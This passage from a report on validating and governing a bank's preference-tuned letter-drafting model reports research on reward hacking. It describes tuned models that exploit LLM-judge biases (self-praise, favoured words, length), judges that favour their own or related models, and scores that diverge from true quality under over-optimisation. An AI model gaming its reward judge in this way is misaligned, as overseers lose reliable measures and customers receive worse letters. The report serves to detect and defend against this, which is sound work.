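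The validator also needs to know what else raises a score. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes two well-documented biases in LLM judges, which favour replies in a particular position and give longer replies higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. She can test for the first by swapping the order of drafts, and for the second by adding three courteous but empty sentences to 200 letters and rescoring them. Correcting for length during training may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and found that a length correction did not stop the tuned model from over-optimising and may have made the problem worse.

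A small bias in the reward can do a lot of damage once a model trains against it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) biased an LLM judge by adding a bonus for certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise, then trained Qwen3-4B against it. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and did so sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On an instruction-following task, it took about 116 training steps to exploit the favoured words and about 478 to exploit self-praise.

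The self-praising model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark that also relies on an LLM judge, with 10.5 against 8.5. A bank that chose between the two by their Arena-Hard scores would have picked the model that was worse at following instructions. Sympathetic phrases probably appear in most good hardship letters, so if the invented bank's judge scores them too highly, tuning is likely to make the model overuse them early on.

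### Judges that favour related models

Several experiments suggest that it is a bad idea for the bank to have one language model write example letters, label pairs and check the result, even though this would be convenient.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models do tasks with criteria that a program could check, such as using no commas, and then had the same models judge the answers. For criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On coding problems, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as other models'. Differences in difficulty explained part of this ratio. When they grouped problems by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in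 three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

Most of the effects were much smaller. Nine of the other eleven judges had ratios below 2 on coding, and the bias was statistically clear for only two judges on the instruction-following test. On medical conversations, where a program can't check the answers, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B nearly 11. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that penalise a fault. A hardship rubric contains many criteria of both kinds, since it covers tone and forbids unauthorised promises.

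A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias without eliminating it. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most was also effective, so the validator can treat disagreement among judges as a warning.

The bank can't apply a standard correction for self-preference because it varies too much between judges. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that it ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrate their own work. A judge may also score its own replies highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the judge's score with a trusted score for the same reply. At the invented bank, experts could score 200 letters, half of them written by models from the judge's family. The validator would then check whether the judge's scores exceed the experts' by more on that half than on the other.

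A ban on models judging their own output would still leave a gap, because a model could judge other models trained on its output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then used the three original models as judges to compare these students. For each student, they measured how far the win rate given by its teacher exceeded the average of the win rates given by that teacher and one other judge. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that average.

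The excess averaged 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students for GPT-4o and Gemini, but it was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The excess grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data. A bank that lets a hosted model write its example letters should therefore record which model it used, and should not use that model or a close relative to validate the result.

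People in finance disagree about how far explicit criteria solve these problems. Breeden (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, accepts that an LLM overseer tends to share the blind spots of the model it oversees, but attributes this to letting the overseer decide what compliance means. Breeden reports, without giving figures, that an LLM overseer works well when business teams list statements that must be true of any compliant message and people review the doubtful cases. Such lists are worth having, but Pombal and colleagues found bias even when a program could verify every criterion. FINOS's *Using Large Language Models for Automated Evaluation*, part of a finance-industry framework for AI governance, also proposes LLM judges for validation and monitoring, because manual review is slow and expensive. This is a good reason to use an LLM judge,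 but it doesn't justify reusing the judge that trained the model.

### When training and validation share a judge

Suppose the bank tunes its model against the judge described earlier, which catches 30 of the 50 breaches in 1,000 replies. The model learns to avoid most of the breaches the judge catches, but the tuning does not discourage the ones it misses.

| Per 1,000 replies | Before tuning | After tuning |
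|---|---|---|
| Breaches the judge detects | 30 | 5 |
| Breaches the judge misses | 20 | 20 |
| Breach rate the judge reports | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| True breach rate | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Tuning has halved the breaches, but a validator who uses the same judge will report a breach rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 2.5%. Over 200,000 letters a year, the bank would expect 1,000 bad letters and send 5,000. Testing fresh letters and using a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

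Correcting for the judge's known miss rate doesn't work either. The judge missed 40% of breaches before tuning, so the validator might divide 0.5% by 0.6 and report about 0.83%, which is only a third of the true rate. The correction fails because tuning mostly removed breaches the judge could detect, and the judge now misses 20 of the remaining 25.

The example also makes the optimistic assumption that undetected breaches stay at 20. A letter loses no points for an undetected breach, so tuning may encourage leaving something out if that makes the letter shorter and friendlier. If undetected breaches doubled to 40, the judge's measured rate would still be 0.5%, while the true rate would be 4.5%.

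The cheapest remedy is to have people read a random sample of the letters that the judge passed. About 2% of those 995 letters contain a breach, so a sample of 400 should include about eight such letters. A judge from another model family would also help, but only where it detects breaches that the training judge misses.

### Reward over-optimisation

Experiments with a second, better measure show this divergence developing during training. In the classic study, published in 2022, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people, because human labels are expensive, and treated its score as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked both scores. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores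 kept rising.

They measured how far a model had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting point. When they sampled $n$ replies and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and with reinforcement learning it followed $R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. These constants describe the reward model, so this $\beta$ is not the setting of the same name in DPO. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much early optimisation helps and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the first formula gives a maximum gain of 1.25 at $d$ = 2.5. At $d$ = 5 the whole gain has gone.

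In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model from moving too far from its starting point but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for the true score.

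Training against rubrics applied by LLM judges produces the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak.

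The gap between the two judges' scores proves little, since one judge may be stricter. But a fixed bias can't explain one judge's scores falling while the other's rise, so the hypothetical bank should stop training when the scores begin to diverge. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, but the bank can afford it for occasional checks.

Yang and colleagues reduced the later decline by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no criterion counted every time. Leaving out about half raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. A bank that tried this would need to keep its absolute limits in the rubric at every step.

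Better judges help a great deal. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, and stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Their most troubling result for a bank came from the run with the better judge. The three stronger models preferred the tuned model's replies on 85.8% of medical prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untuned model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The tuned replies were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded replies for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding faults. The invented bank's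 rubric could easily have the same defect, because listing the disclosures a letter needs is much easier than listing every way it can mislead.

Aouad and colleagues offer a rough guide to how far tuning should go. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula fitted the results closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. In its simplest form, the gain is proportional to

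$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting point brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. For 5,000 pairs, $\log M$ is about 8.5. If only a tenth of the pairs are relevant to a given kind of letter, the figure falls to about 6.2. The theory does not fix an exact stopping point, but a validator who finds a divergence of 30 should ask the developers to explain it.

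Over-optimisation also limits what accuracy tests of a reward model can show before training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which reward models that reason before they score did better than simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers tuned a model against them. The validator therefore has to test the reward model again on letters from the tuned model, since training has selected those letters for their high scores.

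### Checking the tuned model

Developers make the case for conceptual soundness mostly in writing. They should explain why preference tuning suits the task, why the raters' choices are a fair proxy for treating customers well, how they chose the DPO setting $\beta$ and the stopping point, and what they tried and rejected. The validator looks for evidence behind each argument. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies accept that comparing a model with others may be more practical than assessing its theory, which is surely true of a language model.

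The OCC's 2011 text recommends parallel outcomes analysis, which means testing the original and adjusted models against the same real outcomes. If the adjusted model is no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. The invented bank should compare three ways of writing a letter: the tuned model, the untuned model with a careful prompt, and a fixed template with blanks for names, amounts and deadlines. The untuned model is also the baseline for the safety tests.

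Experts read all three letters for each of 400 customers, in random order and without knowing the source of each. They choose the best letter before seeing the rubric, then check each letter against it. Suppose they prefer the tuned model's letter to the untuned model's in 52% of cases. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the tuned model may be no better, and the bank should use the untuned model, which is simpler.

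Customers' behavior can provide evidence that doesn't depend on raters. For a few weeks, the bank could randomly assign customers to the tuned or the untuned model, with staff approving every letter, and count how many eligible customers apply for relief. It would need about 1,250 eligible customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between application rates of 25% and 30%. A large drop in applications under the tuned model would be hard to justify, although applications are an imperfect measure because some customers may choose the wrong form of relief.

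Feedback from staff is useful but one-sided. The OCC's 2011 text warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Complaints handlers will report a draft that makes customers call back angry, but may not notice one that discourages customers from asking for anything.

Fairness needs its own test, because average quality can rise while one group gets worse replies. The validator can take 1,000 real customer letters, rewrite each in less fluent English without changing the facts, and have the model draft a reply to both versions. Suppose the draft omits a form of relief only for the less fluent version in 62 cases, and only for the fluent version in 38. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. The gap is 2.4 percentage points, so if 40,000 of the year's letters are in less fluent English, about 960 more would get an incomplete reply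 than if the same letters had been fluent. The same method works for names that suggest a particular sex or ethnic background. It is often easier than comparing real groups of customers, because a bank may not know its customers' ethnicity or religion.

### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that even a low rate matters, such as a cheerful reminder about arrears sent to someone who has threatened suicide. Suppose the validator tests 3,000 letters and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% confidence limit used earlier for the insurer's letters, three divided by the sample size:

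$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

At 200,000 letters a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 bad letters.

| Independent tests with no failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Bad letters a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

At five minutes a letter, reading 3,000 letters takes 250 hours and reading 30,000 takes 2,500. An LLM judge could read them overnight, but the calculation assumes the checker detects every failure. If the judge misses 40% of failures, a clean result on 3,000 letters can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.17%, or more than 330 letters a year.

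The tests must also be independent and resemble the letters customers send. A set of 3,000 prompts made by rewording 30 letters 100 times each gives the validator much less information than 3,000 real letters. If developers use the failures to fix the model, the validator needs new letters for the next test, because passing the old ones is no longer good evidence of how the model handles others. Retuning each quarter also produces a new model, to which the earlier clean result may not apply. The calculation also assumes that the model writes the same way in tests as in service, which is not guaranteed.

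The bank can learn more from the same effort by testing where failures are likely. If 2% of letters, or 4,000 a year, mention suicide or violence, 3,000 tests on such letters without a failure would put the expected number of failures among them at no more than about four a year. These tests would not measure the failure rate in the other 196,000 letters. The bank should check every letter, not just a sample, for anything that ordinary code can check, such as a required statement or the correct account number.

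### What small firms can do

A small lender may have no one who understands preference tuning except the person who did it. SR 26-2 lets simpler banks manage their models less rigorously, but the lender's customers need accurate letters as much as other lenders' customers do.

A lender that sends only 5,000 letters a year could have staff read every draft properly in about 420 hours, at five minutes each. That would be a better safeguard than most statistical tests, provided the readers stay alert. Breeden cites research showing that people get worse at spotting rare errors in repetitive work. To check that readers stay alert, the lender could insert a few letters with known faults each week and count how many they catch.

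A basic validation also requires only modest staff time. Relabelling 300 pairs at four minutes each takes 20 hours, and reading 400 letters from the tuned model takes about 33. Including the comparison against an untuned model and the write-up, one person might finish in three or four weeks. As the 2011 text allows, the developer could run the technical tests while a manager from outside the project chooses the letters, reviews the results and asks for more.

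If no suitable employee is available, the lender can hire an outside validator. The OCC's 2011 text recommends a clear written scope of work and a contingency plan in case the validator becomes unavailable. It also recommends designating an employee who can understand and evaluate the results to make sure the work is complete and follow up any problems. SR 26-2 is briefer but also calls for proper oversight and clear responsibilities. The scope should give the validator access to the preference pairs, the raters' instructions, the judge's prompt and both versions of the model, because the finished model and a summary of its test scores aren't enough to check most of what matters.

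An outside validator can also have conflicts of interest. The company that sold the labels should not validate them, and the lender should pay the same fee whether or not the validator approves the model. Two small lenders could validate each other's models at little cost if they can share customers' letters lawfully or remove identifying details first. They should not use the same judge and rubric, because both would then tend to miss the same faults.

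## Inventory, documentation, change control and monitoring

A validation result applies to one version of a model, used in one way. The invented bank retunes its model every quarter and occasionally edits its rubric, and the letters it receives change with the economy. It therefore needs records that link each test result to the version tested, and it must decide in advance which changes require another validation.

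### One inventory entry or several

The system that drafts the bank's letters has several parts, including a base model, a tuned model, a rubric and an LLM judge. The bank could list them all in one inventory entry or give each its own.

Regulators differ on what an inventory should list. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies describe an inventory as common practice but leave its contents to the bank. The NAIC has insurers count AI systems and list AI models. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed an inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models", according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, asked MAS not to use those three terms interchangeably. The request was reasonable, because otherwise two banks with identical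 letter systems could report different totals, such as one entry at the first bank and five at the second.

MAS issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

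A single inventory entry shows the system's whole risk to customers and gives that risk one owner. If the bank lists the parts separately, each can look harmless, because the base model writes no letters until somebody tunes it, the judge only produces scores, and the rubric is a document.

But a single entry hides parts that several systems share. Suppose the bank's collections team uses the same judge to check arrears reminders. If the judge misses 40% of breaches, both systems have the same weakness, and two separate entries would not reveal it. SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk, which can come from common data, assumptions or methods. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, goes further in *Guideline E-23* (2025). It includes a model's dependencies among the facts to record and expects institutions to rate externally developed models on their own.

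The best inventory probably has one entry for the system, giving its risk tier and owner's name, and a short linked record for each part.

| Record | What the invented bank enters |
|---|---|
| System: Customer Letters 2.1 | Purpose, approved uses, risk tier, owner, validator, approver, limits, dates of the last and next reviews |
| Base model | Publisher, exact version, licence, and a checksum (a code that changes if anyone alters the file) |
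| Tuned model | Version, and the preference data and settings that produced it |
| Rubric | Version, authors, approver |
| LLM judge | Model and version, its prompt, the rubric version it applies, other systems that use it |
| Reward model | None, because the bank uses DPO |
| Prompt and software | The instructions the model receives with each letter, sampling settings, code that checks account numbers |

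The release number, 2.1, stands for one exact combination of these parts, and changing any part creates a new release. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best cited to NAIC regulators tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks after the testers raised their computing budget tenfold, without any retraining. These tests are a reason to define a release this broadly, because they show that a firm can change a system's risk without changing its model.

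An insurer with an inventory like this may also save some work, because the draft supplement lets it offer an existing list of AI systems instead of Exhibit A.

### The risk tier

Suppose the hypothetical bank sorts its models into low, medium and high risk. Under SR 26-2, the bank would consider each model's inherent risk as well as its purpose and exposure. Inherent risk depends on the model's complexity, the number of assumptions and the quality of the data.

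The purpose points to a high tier because the letters go to people in financial distress, some contain legally required disclosures, and a customer may lose their home after a bad letter.

Exposure is harder to judge because it depends on whether the bank counts dollars or customers. If 50,000 of the year's letters answer hardship requests on loans averaging $8,000, they concern $400 million of lending. At a bank with $40 billion in assets, that is 1%, which would usually put a model in the low or medium tier. Exposure is much higher when measured by customers, because every letter affects one.

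The model's complexity is high by any definition. Nobody can trace a sentence in a letter back through billions of parameters, and the 5,000 labels contain thousands of small assumptions about what customers need.

The bank should put the system in the high tier because of the potential harm to customers. Financial exposure alone would not justify that tier. OSFI lists customer harm among the factors in a model's rating, but SR 26-2 does not mention it. Staff approval of each draft should not lower the tier, because OSFI bases the rating on risk before controls.

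A bank could reasonably object that a letter-writing tool does not belong in the same tier as the models used to set its capital. If every system that affects customers goes in the high tier, validators will have less time for models that could cause the bank to fail. One answer is to limit what the tool does. A version that only acknowledged complaints and gave a date for the full reply could go in the low tier.

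### What goes in the file

SR 26-2 covers documentation in two sentences, which explain that records help a bank keep operating, track recommendations and fix models, but do not list what to keep. Machine learning has more detailed precedents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short document covering a model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its performance for different groups of people. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al.) proposed a matching document for data, with questions such as who collected the data and how much they were paid. Both formats describe a finished product for outsiders, but a validator also needs to know what the developers tried and what their colleagues objected to.

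The invented bank's file starts with the model's purpose and prohibited uses. The purpose is "Drafts replies to complaints and hardship requests for staff to approve." The prohibitions should be just as concrete. For example, nobody may use the model to decide who gets relief, to write to customers in bankruptcy, or to send a letter without approval.

The bank keeps the exact version of the base model it downloaded and a copy of the licence from that day. Publishers sometimes replace a file under the same name or change the terms for later versions, and the copy records the terms the bank agreed to.

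The prompts are real customers' letters, so the file should record the dates they cover, how staff selected them, what personal details staff removed and which kinds of letter are missing. It should point to the letters instead of copying them, so that details of illness and debt don't spread through the bank's risk systems.

The bank also keeps the raters' instructions, including earlier drafts that some raters used, and records each rater's job, training and pay arrangements. OSFI comes closest to requiring this, because its documentation standards include the role of expert judgement, which experts took part and how their input affects the model's output. For each pair, the rater should choose a reason from a short list, such as "more complete" or "better tone", so that a validator can find every case in which a rater preferred a letter because it left something out. At 15 seconds a pair,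 this adds about 21 hours to the labelling of 5,000 pairs.

The bank keeps the reasons for each criterion, and any dissents, with the rubric. Suppose the adviser from the debt charity objected that the weight on brevity would lead the model to leave out forms of relief, and the risk committee overruled her. If customers later turn out not to know their options, the bank can see that she predicted the problem and what evidence the committee relied on. Without that record, the next team might repeat the argument.

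The training settings include the size of each update, $\beta$, the number of passes through the data, the software versions and the random seed, a number that fixes random elements such as the order of the pairs. The seed helps a validator repeat the training, but graphics processors can still produce small differences, so the bank should also keep the trained parameters. Training with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. If two runs differ only in their seed, and the most expensive form of relief appears in 90% of letters from one and 84% from the other, an improvement of three points after a rubric edit could easily be due to chance.

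The file should also cover rejected versions, for a similar reason. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each of which would agree with raters on 80% of pairs in the long run. If their results on 400 held-back pairs vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. A validator who sees only that version would overestimate its long-run agreement rate by about four percentage points. The bank should keep each rejected version's settings, scores and the reason for dropping it, but it need not keep every rejected model.

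The file ends with the test results and known limits. Each limit should be followed by its consequence, as in "tested only in English, so staff write replies to letters in other languages".

The table matches these items to SR 26-2 and to draft 5.0 of the NAIC supplement. "None" in both columns means that neither document calls for the item.

| Item in the file | Closest heading in SR 26-2 | NAIC exhibit |
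|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Model Development | C |
| Prohibited uses | Model Use | C, under limitations |
| Base-model version | Vendor and Other Third-Party Products | C |
| Base-model licence | None | None |
| Origin of prompts | Conceptual Soundness | D, for the listed types of data only |
| Rater instructions and qualifications | None | None |
| Rubric and reasons | Conceptual Soundness | None |
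| Dissents | None | None |
| $\beta$ and other training choices | Conceptual Soundness | None |
| Random seed | None | None |
| Rejected versions | Model Development, as a comparison of alternatives | None |
| Test results | Outcome Analysis | C |
| Known limits | Model Use | C |

A bank or insurer that kept only what these documents name could lose most of the evidence about whose preferences the model learned. On a generous reading, though, the "qualitative judgments" that SR 26-2 mentions could cover the raters' instructions, and an examiner could use the broad narrative questions in Exhibit B to ask about almost anything.

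### Which changes need a new validation

Imsirovic advised insurers to decide in advance which kinds of change should trigger another review. OSFI lists several, including changes to algorithms, parameters or supporting components, significant changes in data, and breaches of performance limits. Firms asked how they could get approval for each modification of a model that keeps learning. OSFI answered, in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, that institutions should set their own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. The invented bank's model changes only when somebody retunes it, which makes the criteria easier to write.

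| Event | Checks to repeat | Who approves | How to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric edit | Rescore the stored pairs, relabel a sample of those whose winner changes, retest the judge, then test the retuned model | Head of complaints, subject to compliance's veto | Restore the old rubric, judge prompt and tuned model together |
| New preference data | Relabel a sample of the new pairs, check them for lost refusals and near-identical drafts, and repeat the before-and-after tests | Head of complaints, after reading the validator's report | Switch back to the previous tuned model |
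| New base model | Everything, including the licence and the comparison with an untuned model | Risk committee | Keep the old model and its software installed for at least a quarter |
| New use | Purpose, risk tier and legal review, plus tests on letters from the new use | Risk committee, which also names an owner for the new use | Withdraw access and have staff write the letters |

The validator can stop any of these releases, and the risk committee settles disputes.

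A rubric edit can make old labels wrong at once, even though the live model doesn't change until the next tuning. In the earlier example, raising the weight on compliance from 0.30 to 0.32 made the stiffer letter win. If the bank stored each draft's score on every criterion, it takes seconds to find every pair whose winner changed. With only "chosen" and "rejected" stored, raters would have to review all 5,000 pairs again, which takes 333 hours at four minutes each. An edit also takes effect immediately if the judge screens live drafts, because the judge's prompt contains the rubric.

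New preference data is the most frequent change, so the bank may want a shorter process for it. The validator could agree to skip full validation and review only the test results when the base model, rubric and settings are unchanged, fewer than a fifth of the pairs are new, and no test score falls by more than two points. Scores could still decline gradually under this rule. Suppose 96% of hardship letters list every form of relief, and each quarterly release lowers that share by one point. No release breaks the two-point rule, but after two years the share is 88%, and 4,000 more of the 50,000 hardship letters a year are incomplete. The bank should therefore compare each release with both the previous release and the first one it fully validated.

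A new base model invalidates most of the earlier evidence. An adapter trained for one model doesn't work properly on another, so the bank has to tune again. It can reuse its preference pairs, but the old model wrote the drafts in them, and the new one may make mistakes that don't appear in those drafts. Developers should collect some pairs from the new model before assuming the old 5,000 are enough.

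The bank should also treat a new version of a hosted judge as a change, even though the bank didn't make it. OSFI includes version updates of external dependencies among the things to monitor. The bank could send the same 200 letters to the judge every week and investigate any change in the scores.

A new use is the easiest change to miss because no file changes. For example, the collections team might find that the model writes good arrears reminders and start pasting its own cases into the complaints tool. Imsirovic told NAIC regulators that firms get into this position gradually, as a pilot works, more people start using the tool, and the firm realises only later that its processes have not kept up. A written prohibition won't stop this by itself, so the bank can also set the tool to accept only letters from the complaints queue and check each month who is using it.

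### Rolling back

To return to an earlier release, the bank needs every part of it, because nobody has tested the old tuned model with a newer prompt. The bank should practise a rollback before it needs one. A duty manager should be able to order a rollback without waiting for the risk committee, since stopping a suspect release for a day does little harm. OSFI expects institutions to keep a retired model and its documents for a set period as a benchmark or fallback.

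An old release can have its own faults. For example, a model tuned in March may never mention a form of relief the bank introduced in June. The bank can reduce this problem by putting its current policies in the prompt and using preference tuning only for how the model writes about them. It should also run the completeness test on the fallback whenever a policy changes. If no earlier release passes, staff can use the fixed template.

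Rolling back a release does not correct letters that customers have already received. If the bank finds a fault three weeks after a release, it will have sent about 12,000 letters. If 2% of them wrongly omit a form of relief, the bank has to find those 240 customers and write to them again, and may have to extend their deadlines. It can do this only if it stored the release number with each letter, which is easy to record but almost impossible to reconstruct later.

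### Monitoring the letters

A downloaded model's parameters stay fixed unless someone changes them, but the bank's customers, products and staff change over time. The bank can watch for problems in four ways, but each misses some of them.

Expert review of a random sample is the most dependable form of monitoring. Suppose experts who don't handle complaints read 100 of the roughly 4,000 letters sent each week, which takes them a little over eight hours. If the usual rate of serious faults is 1%, they will find about one a week. The bank could investigate whenever they find four or more in a week, which would happen by chance about once a year. If the true rate rose to 3%, the bank would take just under three weeks on average to start investigating, and would have sent some 11,000 letters by then. With a larger sample, the bank would detect the rise sooner, but the review would cost more.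 The bank could reasonably double the sample for the first month after each release.

Complaints cost nothing to collect, but they arrive late and rarely reveal omissions. To track complaints about the model, staff need a way to mark those that concern letters it drafted.

Staff edits are far more numerous. The bank should record what changed as well as how often, since correcting a name is very different from adding a missing form of relief. A falling edit rate can mean that the drafts have improved or that staff have stopped reading them. If the share of edited drafts falls from 30% to 10% while the time spent on each draft falls from three minutes to one, it is more likely that staff have stopped reading them.

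A change in the mix of letters can change the fault rate even if the model performs as before. Suppose 6% of replies about job loss contain a fault, compared with 1% of all others. If a large local employer closes and letters about job loss rise from 10% to 25% of all letters, the overall fault rate goes from 1.5% to 2.25%. The bank can spot this shift by sorting each week's letters by subject and comparing the mix with that in its preference data. Retuning might help, but the quickest response is to send letters about job loss to senior staff.

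Imsirovic told the regulators that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of control if it never leads the firm to change anything. He would look for a case in which the firm adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. The invented bank should therefore record the level of each measure that triggers action and the person who must act.

### When staff edits become training data

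Each draft that staff edit seems to give the bank a free preference pair, with the edited version as the chosen reply and the model's original as the rejected one. If staff edit 15% of drafts, the bank gets 30,000 pairs a year, six times its original data set. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies encourage the general idea, noting that user feedback can improve later development.

Staff correct only the errors they notice, and their edits also reflect their own habits. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 hardship drafts omit a form of relief, and staff restore it in 50 of them. In another 100 drafts that were complete, staff delete the paragraph on the most expensive form of relief to shorten the letter. The bank then tunes the model on these edits, which contain twice as many examples of removing relief as of adding it.

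| Per 1,000 hardship letters (invented figures) | Before tuning on edits | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that omit a form of relief | 200 | 280 |
| Omissions that staff correct | 50 | 30 |
| Complete drafts that staff cut | 100 | 30 |
| Share of drafts edited | 15% | 6% |
| Letters sent with an omission | 250 | 280 |

More customers now receive an incomplete letter, even though the edit rate has fallen by more than half, which a manager would naturally read as an improvement in the model. Staff find less to change because the model has learned to write what they would have written. The edit rate was some evidence of the drafts' quality before the bank trained on the edits, but a low rate now mostly shows that the training worked.

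Edits can also be poor training material. An edited letter often differs from the original by one sentence, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of very similar replies can change a model's behavior in unintended ways.

The bank can reserve some of the evidence for testing by randomly setting aside a fifth of customers and never training on edits to their letters. That would still leave about 24,000 pairs a year for training. The model is then not tested on letters it has already seen, but the same staff edit both groups' letters, so their habits affect both the training data and the test. The weekly expert sample avoids that problem as long as the experts don't edit drafts and the bank doesn't train on their findings. Developers will want to use those findings because they describe the model's worst mistakes. The bank can let them fix a fault the experts identified, but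 it should then test the fix on new letters.

Someone independent should also read a few hundred edits and sort them by what they changed before any are used for tuning. In the example, this would have revealed the 100 deletions before the model learned from them.

### Whether the paperwork is worth it

The invented bank might spend 80 hours on the first version of the file, 21 on raters' reasons, 160 on four retunings a year and 433 on the weekly sample. The total is about 700 hours, less than half of one person's year. If the model saves five minutes on each of 200,000 letters, it saves nearly 16,700 hours, so the records and monitoring take about 4% of the time saved.

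A lender that sends 5,000 letters a year would save only about 420 hours. The file, the raters' reasons and the retunings would take 261 of those hours, and reviewing the letters would take more. The lender could retune once a year instead of every quarter, but an untuned model with a good prompt needs no raters, preference data or $\beta$, so most of the file would be unnecessary.

Record-keeping also does harm when it replaces attention. A validator who must respond to all 230 of the Treasury's control objectives has less time to read letters, and a long description of how language models work helps nobody at the bank. Imsirovic remarked that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice.

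The bank can run a drill to find out which records it needs. A manager picks one bad letter from the past year and asks the team to establish, within an afternoon, which release produced it, which preference pairs and which line of the rubric contributed to the fault, who approved them, and which other customers received something similar. Tuning spreads each pair's influence across the whole model, so the team may only be able to identify likely pairs. If it can't identify the release or the approver, the records are incomplete. The bank should consider dropping any document that nobody opens during several drills.

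## Where the frameworks fail for alignment

A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and the people it affects would endorse, and doesn't just score well on tests. The invented bank could keep complete records and pass an independent validation without learning whether its model is aligned. Its validator checks the model against a purpose that no model risk rule requires anyone to question, and has no real-world result that shows whether a letter was good. Tests show what the model does, but not what goals it has learned. Each firm also tests alone, even if dozens of firms have tuned the same base model.

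### A bad purpose carried out well

Under SR 26-2, outcomes analysis evaluates a model "relative to model objectives and business use". If the bank's objective is to settle hardship requests cheaply, a model that does this well will pass the analysis.

Suppose a payment holiday costs the hypothetical bank $400 per customer and a reduced-payment plan costs $150. The tuned model mentions both in every letter, so it passes the completeness test. But it describes the plan first and more favorably, and adds warnings to the description of the holiday, because the raters liked drafts written that way. If this moves 5,000 of the year's 50,000 hardship customers from the holiday to the plan, the bank saves $1.25 million.

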